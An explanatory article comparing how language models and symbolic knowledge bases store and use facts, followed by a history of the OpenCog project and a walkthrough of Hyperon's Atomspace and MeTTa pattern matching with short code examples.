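# Combining symbolic knowledge bases with language models: the OpenCog proposal and its critics

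## What do language models and knowledge bases each store?

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers, summaries and programs. A symbolic knowledge base stores explicit statements made of named symbols, which a program can look up, change and reason over. Either can supply the conclusion of the textbook inference "Socrates is human, so Socrates is mortal", but they hold that information in very different forms, and each is weak roughly where the other is strong. This is the usual motive for neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. OpenCog, an open-source project led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is one of the more ambitious attempts because it aims for artificial general intelligence, not just better question answering.

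### One fact inside a language model

Suppose a user types "Socrates is human, so Socrates is" for the model to continue. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The splits need not follow meaning. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token has a number in a fixed list, and the model uses that number to look up an embedding, a vector (a long row of numbers) that represents the token.

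Embeddings are vectors of numbers in a latent space, where a neural network represents its inputs while it processes them. Directions in this space carry meaning. The essay *LLMs and Beyond* (2025) calculates that a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size Meta uses in its Llama models, has room for more than 10²⁰ vectors that are all at least about 81 degrees apart. A model can therefore keep an enormous number of concepts nearly independent of one another.

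The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a small model. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward step (also called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose vector may start with features of both sport and animals and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. In the Socrates sentence, attention can carry information from "human" to the last position. After the final layer, the model converts the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "mortal" should have one of the highest.

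A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. A large model has billions of weights, which training adjusted little by little to make the actual next token in the training text more probable. They stay the same from one user to the next. Activations are the values the network computes for a particular prompt, and they last only until the answer is finished. Whatever a model retains about Socrates between conversations is therefore in the weights, but no weight or group of weights can be read as the sentence "Socrates is human".

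Researchers have tried to find where a language model stores such a fact. The best-known answer is the feed-forward layers, which seem to work like a key-value table, taking a vector for "Socrates" as the key and returning attributes of Socrates. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews experiments that read and edit facts in these layers, and calls the evidence strong. But a model has many feed-forward layers, so this does not show where a particular fact is stored. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers a model needs to recall a given fact. They took prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and fed some layers the activations from a decoy prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those layers. Across 2,000 facts for each model, recall took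 an average of about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, both small open models, counting the embedding step. These layers were often not consecutive. For about 80% of the facts, a second, larger set of layers was also enough on its own. It is unclear whether models ever use this second set in normal operation, since the researchers found it only by intervening, but the main result is fairly damaging to the idea that each fact is stored in a single place.

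The step from "human" to "mortal" raises a similar doubt. The sentence is a stock example in logic courses, so a model could produce it from memory. Models can do more than that. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found internal features for Texas between Dallas and Austin, and when they swapped in the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one, so a user cannot tell from the output alone which route produced the answer.

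### The same fact in a knowledge base

A knowledge base holds the same content as something a person can read:

- Fact: (Socrates, is a, human)
- Rule: if (X, is a, human), then (X, is, mortal)

A knowledge base can store a fact as a triple, made up of a subject, a relation and an object. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains a standard format for triples called RDF, and its *RDF 1.2 Primer* gives the example of Bob being a friend of Alice. Since the object of one triple can be the subject of another, *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* treats a set of triples as a graph, with subjects and objects as nodes and relations as arrows between them. A large store of this kind is commonly called a knowledge graph. RDF now also allows a whole triple to be the object of another, as Downes (2026) explains in a note on the *RDF 1.2 Primer*, so a store can record that Mary believes something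 without recording it as true.

A program gets an answer by sending a query, which is a triple with a blank in it. The query (Socrates, is, ?) matches nothing at first, because nobody entered a triple about mortality. The program then applies the inference rule. It searches for triples that fit the "if" part, finds that X can be Socrates, and replaces X with Socrates in the "then" part to get (Socrates, is, mortal). It may do this when the question arrives, or beforehand for every human in the store. Either way, it can list which fact and which rule it used.

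The rule is powerful because it isn't specific to Socrates. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, writes that a rule with variables holds for any value of those variables, including values that never occurred in the data it was learned from. He adds that a program can apply a chain of rules over any number of steps without accumulating small numerical errors, as neural networks do. He is right about rules without exceptions, but most everyday rules have some. If each of ten steps holds 95% of the time, and the exceptions are independent, the whole chain holds only about 60% of the time, even if the logic is exact.

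### Where each is strong

A language model covers far more than a knowledge base, because triples take labour to produce. *Unifying Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists incompleteness first among the weaknesses of knowledge graphs. The largest graph it cites had about 488 million entities and 1.7 billion relations, which still leaves out most of what an ordinary library contains. The model is also far more tolerant of wording, and can handle a question such as whether Socrates was the sort of thing that dies. A query to a knowledge base has to use the store's own identifiers. If one editor wrote "human" and another wrote "person", a rule about humans will not apply to anyone the second editor entered until someone adds a statement that the two terms mean the same. The identifiers are strict because, as the tutorial site Learn X in Y minutes points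 out, unique identifiers let a program tell a book title from a job title.

A knowledge base is easier to inspect and correct than a language model. Anyone can read a triple, and an editor can delete it, provided the program also withdraws any conclusions it derived from that triple. With a model, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their tracing method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, try to list a network's concepts one by one. How well a model can be corrected is harder to judge. Researchers have edited single facts in the weights, so *LLMs and Beyond* goes too far in claiming that there is no tractable way to update what a model has learned. But the best place to edit is often not the place where the researchers' methods locate the fact. Hochman and colleagues suggest this is because an edit works by breaking some necessary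 stage of the computation, wherever the fact itself may be.

Language models do not always use the facts they store consistently. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which further training on "A is B" did not teach models "B is A", although models handle such reversals much better when the statement is in the prompt. Models also combine facts unreliably. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a persistent gap in which models answer two questions correctly but fail the question that joins them. The gap is narrowing. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died, and required immediate answers with no written reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, since succeeded by Gemini 4, got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones right.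 A graph handles both reversals and combinations easily, since a program can search a triple from either end and follow links as far as they go. Editors can still enter contradictory triples, but a program can be set to look for them.

### Hallucination and the answer "not known"

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no source. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. These are extrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the prompt, as when the same model miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

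The first part of their explanation concerns facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. They prove that after its initial training on text, a model should get such facts wrong at least as often as the share of them that appeared only once in that text. If 20% of the birthdays appeared once, the expected error rate is at least 20%. By this account, a model is unlikely to be wrong about the mortality of Socrates, which is mentioned in many texts, but may well be wrong about the birthday of a minor official. Hallucination is still avoidable, since a model that always answers "I don't know" never errs. The second part explains why later training has not fixed the problem. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy.

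*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) changed the incentive to guess. Its test has 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software, which models answer without search tools. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and an abstention scores zero, so a guess improves the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best reached 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was 81%.

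Models have improved greatly since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision that omits questions that had become too easy, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% correctly and has a net score of 67. These figures imply that it answers about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it does not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of only 4%. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a similar split between the Jais models, which mostly abstain when they cannot answer, and most of the open models and two of the three leading commercial ones in the comparison, which nearly always guess. The claim that language models cannot admit ignorance is therefore out of date, since some do so reliably, although the most knowledgeable one does not.

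A knowledge base returns nothing when a query has no match, instead of making up an answer. An empty result can mean that the statement is false or only that nobody entered it, and RDF uses the second interpretation. A knowledge base can also contain wrong triples, which it returns in the same way as correct ones.

### Three ways of combining them

Pan and colleagues classify ways of combining language models and knowledge graphs by which one helps the other. Most commonly, the graph helps the model. In a technique called retrieval, when a user asks about Socrates, a program fetches the triples that mention him and adds them to the prompt, and the model words the answer. Developers can also feed the graph to the model during training. In the reverse arrangement, the model adds to the graph. Given a sentence about the hemlock, it writes the triple (Socrates, died of, poison). This can reduce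 the labour that limits the size of graphs, but it can also add hallucinations that look like any other entry.

The remaining possibility is a single system in which the language model and the knowledge base have equal roles and, in the fullest version, share a representation, so that what one learns is immediately available to the other. Few systems get that far. *LEC-KG* (2026), which proposes a feedback loop between a model and a graph, notes that existing methods mostly run in one direction. Researchers also disagree about what the shared representation should be. *LLMs and Beyond* proposes latent space, in the form of an external store of embeddings, linked to sources, that a model reads directly without converting them to text. A footnote to the essay concedes, however, that vector databases are poor at holding large sets of named entities and relations, which graph databases hold well.

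d'Avila Garcez draws a different line, according to where the reasoning happens. In a hybrid system the network and the symbolic part remain separate and exchange messages, as when a proof-checking program tests a model's output. In an integrated system the logic goes into the network itself, through its architecture or through the training objective. A model that consults a graph is a hybrid, and so is a graph that a model fills. A shared representation could be built either way, though the integrated route requires someone to translate between weights and symbols, and d'Avila Garcez regards the extraction of knowledge from a network as the main bottleneck of the whole field. For networks as large as today's language models he thinks it may be impossible.

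OpenCog proposes to join language models and knowledge bases around a store of symbols called the Atomspace. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes the current version of the software, presents the Atomspace as a metagraph, a graph whose links can join any number of nodes and can also point to other links. Programs in its programming language, MeTTa, are part of the store and can rewrite it. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) adds the connection to language models. The developers would wrap a model as a "Neural Space", which the rest of the system can query like another Atomspace, and software would translate automatically between ordinary language and MeTTa. A question about Socrates could then start in the model, go to the Atomspace for the inference and return as a sentence. A program in the Atomspace could also send questions to the model. This arrangement is a hybrid in d'Avila Garcez's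 sense. The proposal also includes an option to use logical reasoning in the Atomspace to guide repeated retraining of the model, which would take it some way towards integration.

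## What has the OpenCog project built since the 1990s?

Hyperon is the fourth system in a line that began in the late 1990s with Webmind, continued with the Novamente Cognition Engine, and became OpenCog in 2008, when Goertzel's team published much of Novamente's code. The aim has hardly changed. Goertzel defined general intelligence in a 1991 book as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and he has hoped to reach and then surpass human-level general intelligence. None of the systems has come close. The software has changed a good deal, and so has the team's explanation of what limited the previous version.

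Goertzel told most of the early history himself in a 2023 talk, reprinted in *OpenCog Hyperon*. A founder's account deserves the usual caution, although he is franker about failure than most founders are.

### Webmind and Novamente

Goertzel recalls losing patience with academic AI as a teenager because so much of it consisted of hand-written rules. He thought it absurd to type in everything a mind needs to know. He preferred to think of a mind as a large collection of patterns that recognise one another, recombine and form habits, an idea he took partly from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In the early 1990s he tried to program small systems of this kind and got nothing practical out of them. He could not tell whether the approach was wrong or the programs were too small.

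Webmind was designed to work at a large scale, with many small programs, or agents, running on computers across the internet and each looking for patterns. Goertzel hoped that systems like it might become the hub of a "global brain". Webmind never became practical, and he blames the technology of the time.

Novamente kept Webmind's philosophy but reorganized the program. Webmind's main loop went from agent to agent, and each agent did part of the thinking. Novamente's main loop went from one mental process to the next (logical inference, say, then a search for useful small programs), and every process worked on the same central store of nodes and links. The team called this store the Atomspace, and it is the one part of the design that has survived every rewrite since. The team made the change to suit ordinary computers, which keep memory and processor apart and so handle one large shared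 store better than many independent agents. Goertzel still thinks that Webmind would have suited the Connection Machine, a computer with a very large number of small processors that he tried briefly in the mid-1990s.

By his account, Novamente led to research papers and "some limited practical deployments", mostly in language processing and signal analysis. These are modest results for a system meant to lead to general intelligence, but Webmind produced less.

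### OpenCog Classic and its uses

In January 2008 the team released a large part of Novamente's code as free software under the name OpenCog. Developers now call this version OpenCog Classic to tell it apart from Hyperon. The "open" in the name referred both to the licence and to the hope that a large community of volunteers would refine the system until it reached general intelligence.

The volunteers included Linas Vepstas, who became one of the main developers and wrote the pattern matcher, which finds every place in the Atomspace that fits a template with blanks in it. Over the years he extended it until it was practically a programming language, able to change the Atomspace while searching it. Other parts of Classic handled uncertain reasoning, the evolution of small programs, the allocation of computing effort, and English input and output. An early OpenCog blog post on Open Hub, a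 directory of open-source software, describes student projects, two of which improved OpenBiomind, a related toolkit for analysing biological data. One student built a graphical interface for it, and another added a machine-learning technique whose results on real data "seem good", according to the post.

Biology has remained a favourite application. By 2023 Rejuve Biotech, a company connected to the project, was studying fruit flies that live five to eight times as long as normal ones. The team was experimenting with OpenCog's methods for reasoning under uncertainty to work out which of the flies' advantages might carry over to humans. A sensible argument for this choice is that the data are too few for the usual deep-learning methods. The team described the experiment as ongoing and gave no findings.

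The project also had early plans for virtual worlds. Around 2007 Goertzel wanted to start with a "baby-like" AI and train it in a simulated world such as Second Life, and the project later listed a simulated dog among its possible uses. In 2023 the project still planned to create virtual characters, this time in an online world called Sophiaverse.

The robots brought far more publicity. OpenCog began working with the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics in 2013, and Goertzel became the company's chief scientist. Hanson's best-known robot, Sophia, ran in 2018 on a mixture of scripted lines, a chat system and OpenCog. That year Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, called the project "complete bullshit", and other experts objected to Hanson's description of Sophia as "basically alive". Their complaint was chiefly about how the company presented the robot, so it is weak evidence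 about the quality of OpenCog's code. The mixture also makes demonstrations hard to interpret, because an audience cannot tell which part produced a given sentence. The same problem affects Grace, a robot for elder care, whose dialogue system in 2023 combined general-purpose language models, some specially trained networks and OpenCog Classic, which dealt with aspects of meaning and memory. Measuring Classic's contribution would require comparing Grace's conversations with and without it.

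### Learning a grammar from raw text

OpenCog's longest research effort has more informative results. Classic processed English with Link Grammar, in which every word has connectors that must fit those of other words, like pieces of a jigsaw. "Cat" needs a word such as "the" on its left, and must be either the subject of a verb on its right or the object of a verb on its left. "Chased" needs a subject on its left and an object on its right. People wrote all of the English dictionary's roughly 8,000 rules by hand, the kind of work that Goertzel had found absurd in his youth.

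Vepstas and Goertzel (2014), in *Learning Language from a Large (Unannotated) Corpus*, proposed that a program should work out the rules by itself, from text that nobody had marked up. The core of their method is a loop:

1. Treat every word as an item.
2. Measure how strongly the items go together.
3. Group items that behave alike into classes.
4. Treat the classes as new items and go back to step 2.

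The usual measure in step 2 is mutual information, which for a pair of words is the logarithm (to base 2) of how many times more often they occur together than chance would predict. A pair that occurs eight times as often as chance scores 3. Since "the book has" and "the dog has" are both common, the program would put "book" and "dog" in one class, in effect discovering nouns. On a later round it might find that "dog" occurs with "barks" and "book" never does, and split the class into living and lifeless things. Vepstas and Goertzel hoped that grammar would lead to meaning in this way, and that a large enough body of text would supply everything a program needs to understand and produce language. They were unsure whether Wikipedia was large enough but guessed that the Web certainly was.

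OpenCog's unsupervised language learning project was under way by 2018. *Statistical parsing and unambiguous word representation in OpenCog's Unsupervised Language Learning project* (Castillo Domenech and Suarez Madrigal, 2018), a master's thesis advised by Goertzel, covers the first steps. Glushchenko and colleagues (2018) presented the project at the annual conference on artificial general intelligence in *Unsupervised Language Learning in OpenCog*. Before a program can group words by their connectors, it needs a parse of each sentence, a diagram of which words link to which. The team's parser chose the links that gave the sentence the highest total mutual information. A second program, the grammar learner, then identified the connectors from these diagrams and grouped the words into classes.

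The clearest results are in an April 2019 mailing-list thread, *Testing the same unsupervisedly learned grammars on different kinds of corpora*. Anton Kolonin, who led the experiments, reported that the grammar learner was 100% accurate on sentences from children's books in which every word occurred at least five times, and 62% accurate on all sentences. Vepstas replied that this was news to be "shouted from off of rooftops", since machines are supposed to need far more examples than people do. Half an hour later he found out that the learner had worked from parses made with the hand-written Link Grammar instead of raw text, and that the team had scored it against those same parses. In that case, he wrote, a perfect score only proved that the code had no serious bugs.

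Goertzel thought it proved slightly more. There are many ways to group words and derive rules, and the team now had one that worked when the parses were good, though he agreed that it was not yet the breakthrough they wanted. The hard part was getting good parses from raw text. At the amounts of text they could process, he said, the automatic parses had error rates well above 30%. Vepstas replied that this should hardly matter, because correct links repeat from sentence to sentence while mistakes are scattered, so the grouping stage ought to filter the mistakes out. He expected a learner given parses with 30% errors to recover a grammar more than 80% accurate. He said he could not prove it, and proposed testing it by deliberately adding errors to the good parses. Goertzel asked Kolonin to put the experiment on the list.

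The perfect score had other limits. Vepstas estimated that the books contained 50,000 different words, of which only 5,000 to 8,000 appeared more than five times. Kolonin warned that the algorithm was over-fitting, or memorising particular cases instead of finding general rules. *Programmatic Link Grammar Induction for Unsupervised Language Learning* (Glushchenko, Suarez, Kolonin and colleagues, 2019), the published version of the work, reports only "preliminary results" on artificial and real text.

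Vepstas continued the work. Vepstas (2013), a set of project notes that he updated until November 2022, lists one of the two remaining branches as "mothballed", with some good ideas that were not workable for the time being. He reported more experiments at a meeting in 2022, and Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, recorded changes to the code as late as June 2025. After more than a decade, the loop had still not produced the general language system described in the 2014 plan. The plan was right that raw text contains enough to learn a language from, but neural language models did so with a different method. Goertzel partly anticipated this, suggesting in the 2019 thread that neural networks should guide the parser.

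### Why the team started again

By about 2020 the developers had long complained that Classic did not scale and was hard to use. An experiment led to a third complaint. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, who later became the core developers of Hyperon's language MeTTa, connected Classic to Torch, a widely used library for building and training neural networks. They wanted programs in which a network recognises things and the Atomspace reasons about them. The connection worked, but Goertzel describes it as inefficient because OpenCog was considerably slower than the neural software, especially when that software ran on graphics chips (GPUs).

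He gave no timings, but this would hurt performance because a GPU speeds up neural networks much more than graph searches. A neural network mostly multiplies large blocks of numbers, and a GPU performs thousands of those multiplications at once. A graph search follows one link after another, and each step depends on what the last one found, so a GPU can do much less of the work in parallel. Suppose one step of a combined program takes 100 milliseconds, 95 in the Atomspace and 5 in the network. A GPU that makes the network ten times faster saves only 4.5 milliseconds. Training makes the problem worse because the program has to repeat the step for a very large number of examples.

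The slow connection to Torch was, in Goertzel's words, "a meaningful part" of what led to Hyperon. The developers also wanted to build in new mathematics from the start. It would describe reasoning, learning and other processes as operations on one kind of graph, so that a process that gets stuck can pass its problem to another, which Goertzel calls cognitive synergy. They considered using an existing graph database but decided that none could do the matching they needed. They also moved the programming features out of Vepstas's pattern matcher, which only searches in Hyperon, and into MeTTa. Goertzel was uneasy about creating a new language. He had concluded in the 1990s that AI researchers should resist doing so, after watching people set out to build a better tool and spend most of their careers on it. His defence is that the team had already built prototypes elsewhere and knew what the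 language had to do.

### Hyperon up to late 2026

In October 2023 the team planned to release an alpha version, an early release for developers, around the end of March 2024. Its main parts would be the MeTTa interpreter and a version of the Atomspace that runs across many machines. The team was also considering demonstrations to go with it, including an assistant that plays Minecraft, a rewritable memory for the language models that control the robots' conversation, and a tool for estimating a person's biological age.

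The ASI Alliance, made up of SingularityNET and two other blockchain organisations, Fetch.ai and CUDOS, unveiled "Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1" in Lisbon on 13 November 2025, about nineteen months after the planned date. Developers could have tried parts of it earlier because the code had been open throughout. Goertzel said in the announcement that the Atomspace and MeTTa were now "extremely fast and scalable", but gave no measurements. The announcement includes none of the demonstrations from the 2023 list. The alliance acknowledged that the speed currently applies to tasks that involve a lot of pattern matching on sparse data, and said later modules would extend it to "denser workloads". Neural networks are among the densest workloads, so the old difficulty with Torch may not be entirely solved.

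The alliance launched Alpha 1 together with a test network for a new blockchain, ASI:Chain, and presented the two as parts of one technology. Eight days later Sandra (2025), a user of the Hyperon forum, asked whether the framework could run on the test network and was told "not yet". The reply also listed at least two versions of the Atomspace and three interpreters for MeTTa, so the alpha is probably closer to a set of related experiments than to one finished program.

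In August 2025 Goertzel presented an eleven-page paper, also called *OpenCog Hyperon*, at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. A long whitepaper followed in early December. MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025), a news item on a cryptocurrency exchange's site, summarises it. The whitepaper describes PRIMUS, a design for the mental processes that would run on top of Hyperon, and includes plans for new kinds of neural network. These are proposals, and most of the experiments are still to come.

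The alliance promised to release new versions rapidly in response to developers' feedback. A year later, independent users of Hyperon and published measurements of what it can do are hard to find.

### Who paid

Until 2017, OpenCog relied on small sums from many sources. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sponsored some of the first developers in 2008 and later stopped. Google funded students through its Summer of Code programme. The Hong Kong government, Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Hanson Robotics also provided money. The financier Jeffrey Epstein's foundation gave Goertzel $100,000 in 2001 and also supported OpenCog.

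In 2017 OpenCog became a founding member of SingularityNET, which Goertzel set up to distribute AI services over a blockchain and financed through a heavily oversubscribed public sale of a crypto token. The press reported at the time that more than fifty companies, including Huawei and Cisco, used OpenCog. Six years later Goertzel mentioned only "a few practical applications" of OpenCog, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure unless most of those companies were just trying it out.

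The new money gave Hyperon a paid team and also shaped the product. MeTTa now has to be both a language for reasoning and the main language for contracts on ASI:Chain, meaning programs that a blockchain runs and enforces. The commercial projects that the team named in 2023 all had connections to SingularityNET. But Goertzel was already arguing in the 1990s that no single company or state should control a powerful AI, so it would be unfair to conclude that the funders bent the project towards blockchains. He also briefly considered decentralised money at the time, but expected it to be too slow to compete with Mastercard and Visa. Still, an organisation that finances itself with a traded token has a reason to publicise its milestones, and announcements make up much of the recent record.

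The peer-reviewed part has a similar problem. According to DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, Goertzel heads SingularityNET, the OpenCog Foundation, the company TrueAGI and the AGI Society. The 2018 and 2019 grammar papers and the 2025 Hyperon paper appeared at the same conference. Goertzel co-edited its proceedings in 2018 and 2019, and Kolonin and Matthew Iklé, a co-author of the 2023 Hyperon paper, co-edited them in 2025. Such overlap is common in small fields and does not make the papers wrong, but their acceptance is weaker evidence than it would be at a conference with no ties to the project.

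### The team's explanation, and Cyc

Goertzel says "we have pretty much failed" to build the community he hoped for, because Classic was never easy to use, it had no simple and impressive demonstrations for newcomers, and hardly anyone was interested in general intelligence until recently. He adds that work on Hyperon proceeded in a "somewhat insular manner" up to 2023. He attributes the technical shortfall mostly to insufficient scale, first in the hardware of the 1990s and then in Classic's software.

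These explanations are plausible, but the one about scale lacks the evidence that supported it for neural networks, which kept improving as they grew. Nobody has published comparable results for an Atomspace, showing the same reasoning system getting steadily better at some task as the store becomes larger. A fast Hyperon would at least make that experiment possible. Goertzel's 2014 book put the singularity, the point at which AI begins to outrun human understanding, ten years away "if we really really try". By 2023 he was predicting it by 2031.

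The history of Cyc makes lack of money a less convincing explanation. Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984, and his staff wrote down common sense by hand as logical statements, an approach Goertzel had found absurd. Lenat expected that with enough of these statements the system would start to learn by reading. In *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Yuxi Liu estimates that the project produced about 30 million statements and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years, which is roughly 60 statements per person per working day. Liu concludes that there is still no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc, and partly blames the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc a catastrophic failure in 2015.

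Cyc did find customers, however. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a company called Lucid was selling systems based on it. With the Cleveland Clinic, Lucid was building a tool that would let doctors look for candidates for clinical studies by typing requests such as "find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation on the sac around the heart), and would show its reasoning for each patient it chose. This is a good use of a symbolic store, because the field is narrow, a wrong answer is serious, and someone will want to check it. OpenCog has no such customer on record, but its source code is public, so outsiders can study and change every part of it. Cycorp let outsiders run versions of Cyc's inference engine for free but kept the source code private.

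## How does an Atomspace store facts and reason with them?

An Atomspace stores everything as Atoms, including facts, rules and the programs that apply the rules to the facts. Hyperon's developers chose this design so that a program could examine and change its own rules as easily as its data.

### Four kinds of Atom

MeTTa has four kinds of Atom. Potapov explains them in *OpenCog Hyperon*:

- A symbol is a bare name, such as `Plato` or `Human`. It has no built-in meaning, and all that the store holds about Plato is in the other Atoms that mention the symbol.
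- A variable is a blank that a search can fill in. Its name starts with a dollar sign, as in `$x`.
- An expression is a list of Atoms in brackets, such as `(Human Plato)`. The list can be of any length and can contain other expressions.
- A grounded Atom wraps something from outside the language, such as a number, a piece of Python code or an entire neural network.

Expressions inside expressions are what make the Atomspace a metagraph. In Potapov's comparison, an ordinary graph is a collection of triples, and a metagraph is a collection of trees, because each link can branch into further links. Suppose Mary believes that John gave a dog, Rex, to Anna. In MeTTa this takes one expression:

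```
(Believes Mary (Gave John Rex Anna))
```

The gift is awkward to express in triples because it involves three things and a triple relates only two. An editor has to invent an identifier for the event, say gift1, and enter (gift1, giver, John), (gift1, item, Rex) and (gift1, recipient, Anna). The editor then has to record that Mary believes all of this without recording it as true. RDF helps by allowing one triple to be the object of another, but this covers only one triple at a time, so the editor has to either record three separate beliefs for Mary or invent another identifier for the group.

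Triples can therefore express the same thing, and Potapov accepts that a metagraph can be encoded as an ordinary graph. He objects that the encoding adds auxiliary nodes, which the software that indexes and searches the graph has to treat specially. A metagraph is more convenient, and perhaps faster, but it can't express anything that triples can't.

The same nesting lets an Atomspace store a rule as a statement. The rule that humans are mortal is written `(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))`, and a program can look it up, count it or delete it like any fact.

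### Matching a pattern

Programs search an Atomspace with an operation called `match`. It needs three things: a store to search, a pattern to look for, and a template for the result. The following program is one of Potapov's examples with two of the variables renamed. In it, `&self` means the store that contains the program itself:

```
(Fact (Human Plato))
(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))
! (match &self (, (Implies $condition $conclusion) (Fact $condition)) (Inferred $conclusion))
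```

The interpreter, the software that runs MeTTa programs, puts the first two lines in the Atomspace. It evaluates the third line immediately because of the exclamation mark. The comma joins two smaller patterns, and both must match with the same values for their variables.

1. The interpreter looks for something that fits `(Implies $condition $conclusion)` and finds the rule. Now `$condition` stands for `(Human $x)` and `$conclusion` for `(Mortal $x)`.
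2. The second pattern, `(Fact $condition)`, has become `(Fact (Human $x))`. The interpreter finds `(Fact (Human Plato))`, which fits if `$x` is Plato.
3. That value carries over to `$conclusion`, which becomes `(Mortal Plato)`.
4. The interpreter fills in the template and returns `(Inferred (Mortal Plato))`.

If the store also held `(Fact (Human Socrates))`, the same line would return two results. These results are only output, so the program has to add them to the Atomspace to use them later.

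The second step is the important one. In an ordinary database only the query has blanks, but here the interpreter filled in a blank in the stored rule. This two-sided matching, called unification, finds values for the variables in two expressions that make the expressions identical. Suppose the store contains `(Likes $a $a)`, meaning that everyone likes themselves. The query `(Likes Plato $who)` matches it and gives Plato. The query `(Likes Plato Socrates)` does not match, because `$a` would have to be both Plato and Socrates.

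The team could not find this kind of matching in any existing graph database, although the programming language Prolog has used it since the 1970s. Potapov objects that Prolog is tied to one style of reasoning, and that languages like it can only query large knowledge bases from outside rather than work with them directly.

### Programs that change their own rules

MeTTa uses the same matching to run programs. A function is a stored equality, and to evaluate an expression the interpreter looks for an equality whose left side unifies with it, then replaces the expression with the right side. Another of Potapov's examples concerns a frog:

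```
(= (green $x) (frog $x))
(= (frog $x) (and (croaks $x) (eat_flies $x)))
(= (croaks Fritz) True)
(= (eat_flies Fritz) True)
! (green Fritz)
```

The interpreter replaces `(green Fritz)` with `(frog Fritz)`, then with the two conditions for being a frog, and ends with True. The store has nothing about Sam, so `(green Sam)` produces `(and (croaks Sam) (eat_flies Sam))`, the facts someone would need to find out, rather than True or False. This is more useful than the empty result that a triple store returns. The program also works backwards, so if a user asks which `$x` is green, the interpreter answers Fritz.

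Since functions are stored Atoms, a program can replace them while it runs. MeTTa has operations for removing and adding Atoms, and three lines are enough to change a setting that other functions depend on:

```
(= (minimum-confidence) 0.5)
! (remove-atom &self (= (minimum-confidence) 0.5))
! (add-atom &self (= (minimum-confidence) 0.8))
```

From then on, every function that calls `(minimum-confidence)` gets 0.8. A program could replace an inference rule in the same way, or write a new one after finding a regularity in the data. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) presents this as the real purpose of MeTTa, in which programs are themselves knowledge and the knowledge can transform itself.

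This freedom can make code harder to maintain. Adam Vandervorst, one of MeTTa's developers, reports in *OpenCog Hyperon* that a programmer had used the comma symbol to mean a pair. The programmer's code stopped working when the team later gave the comma its special meaning inside `match`, the one it has in the Plato example. Vandervorst suggests separate namespaces and automatic warnings, and expects a complete solution to take significant effort. A system that rewrites its own rules could break programs in the same way, so its changes will need at least as much checking as those made by the developers.

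A program can query the definition of a function written in MeTTa, for instance to count its arguments. It cannot do this with a grounded function, because the definition is in another language, so the programmer has to describe the function by hand. Putting a neural network inside a grounded Atom therefore does not make the network easier to inspect, although Hyperon's Neural Spaces let programs query a neural network with patterns.

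### Strength and confidence

OpenCog reasons with rules that have exceptions using Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which attaches two numbers, strength and confidence, to each statement. Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, defines strength as the estimated probability that the statement is true. Confidence is how certain that estimate is, and it rises with the amount of evidence. A coin that landed heads in 5 of 10 throws and one that landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 both give "this coin lands heads" a strength of 0.5, but the confidence is much higher for the second coin.

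Single terms have strengths too. The strength of "cat" is the probability that a randomly chosen object is a cat, which depends on the set it is chosen from. Goertzel points out that "cat" is more probable than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life and less probable in cosmic physics. PLN therefore generally needs a stated context to make inferences.

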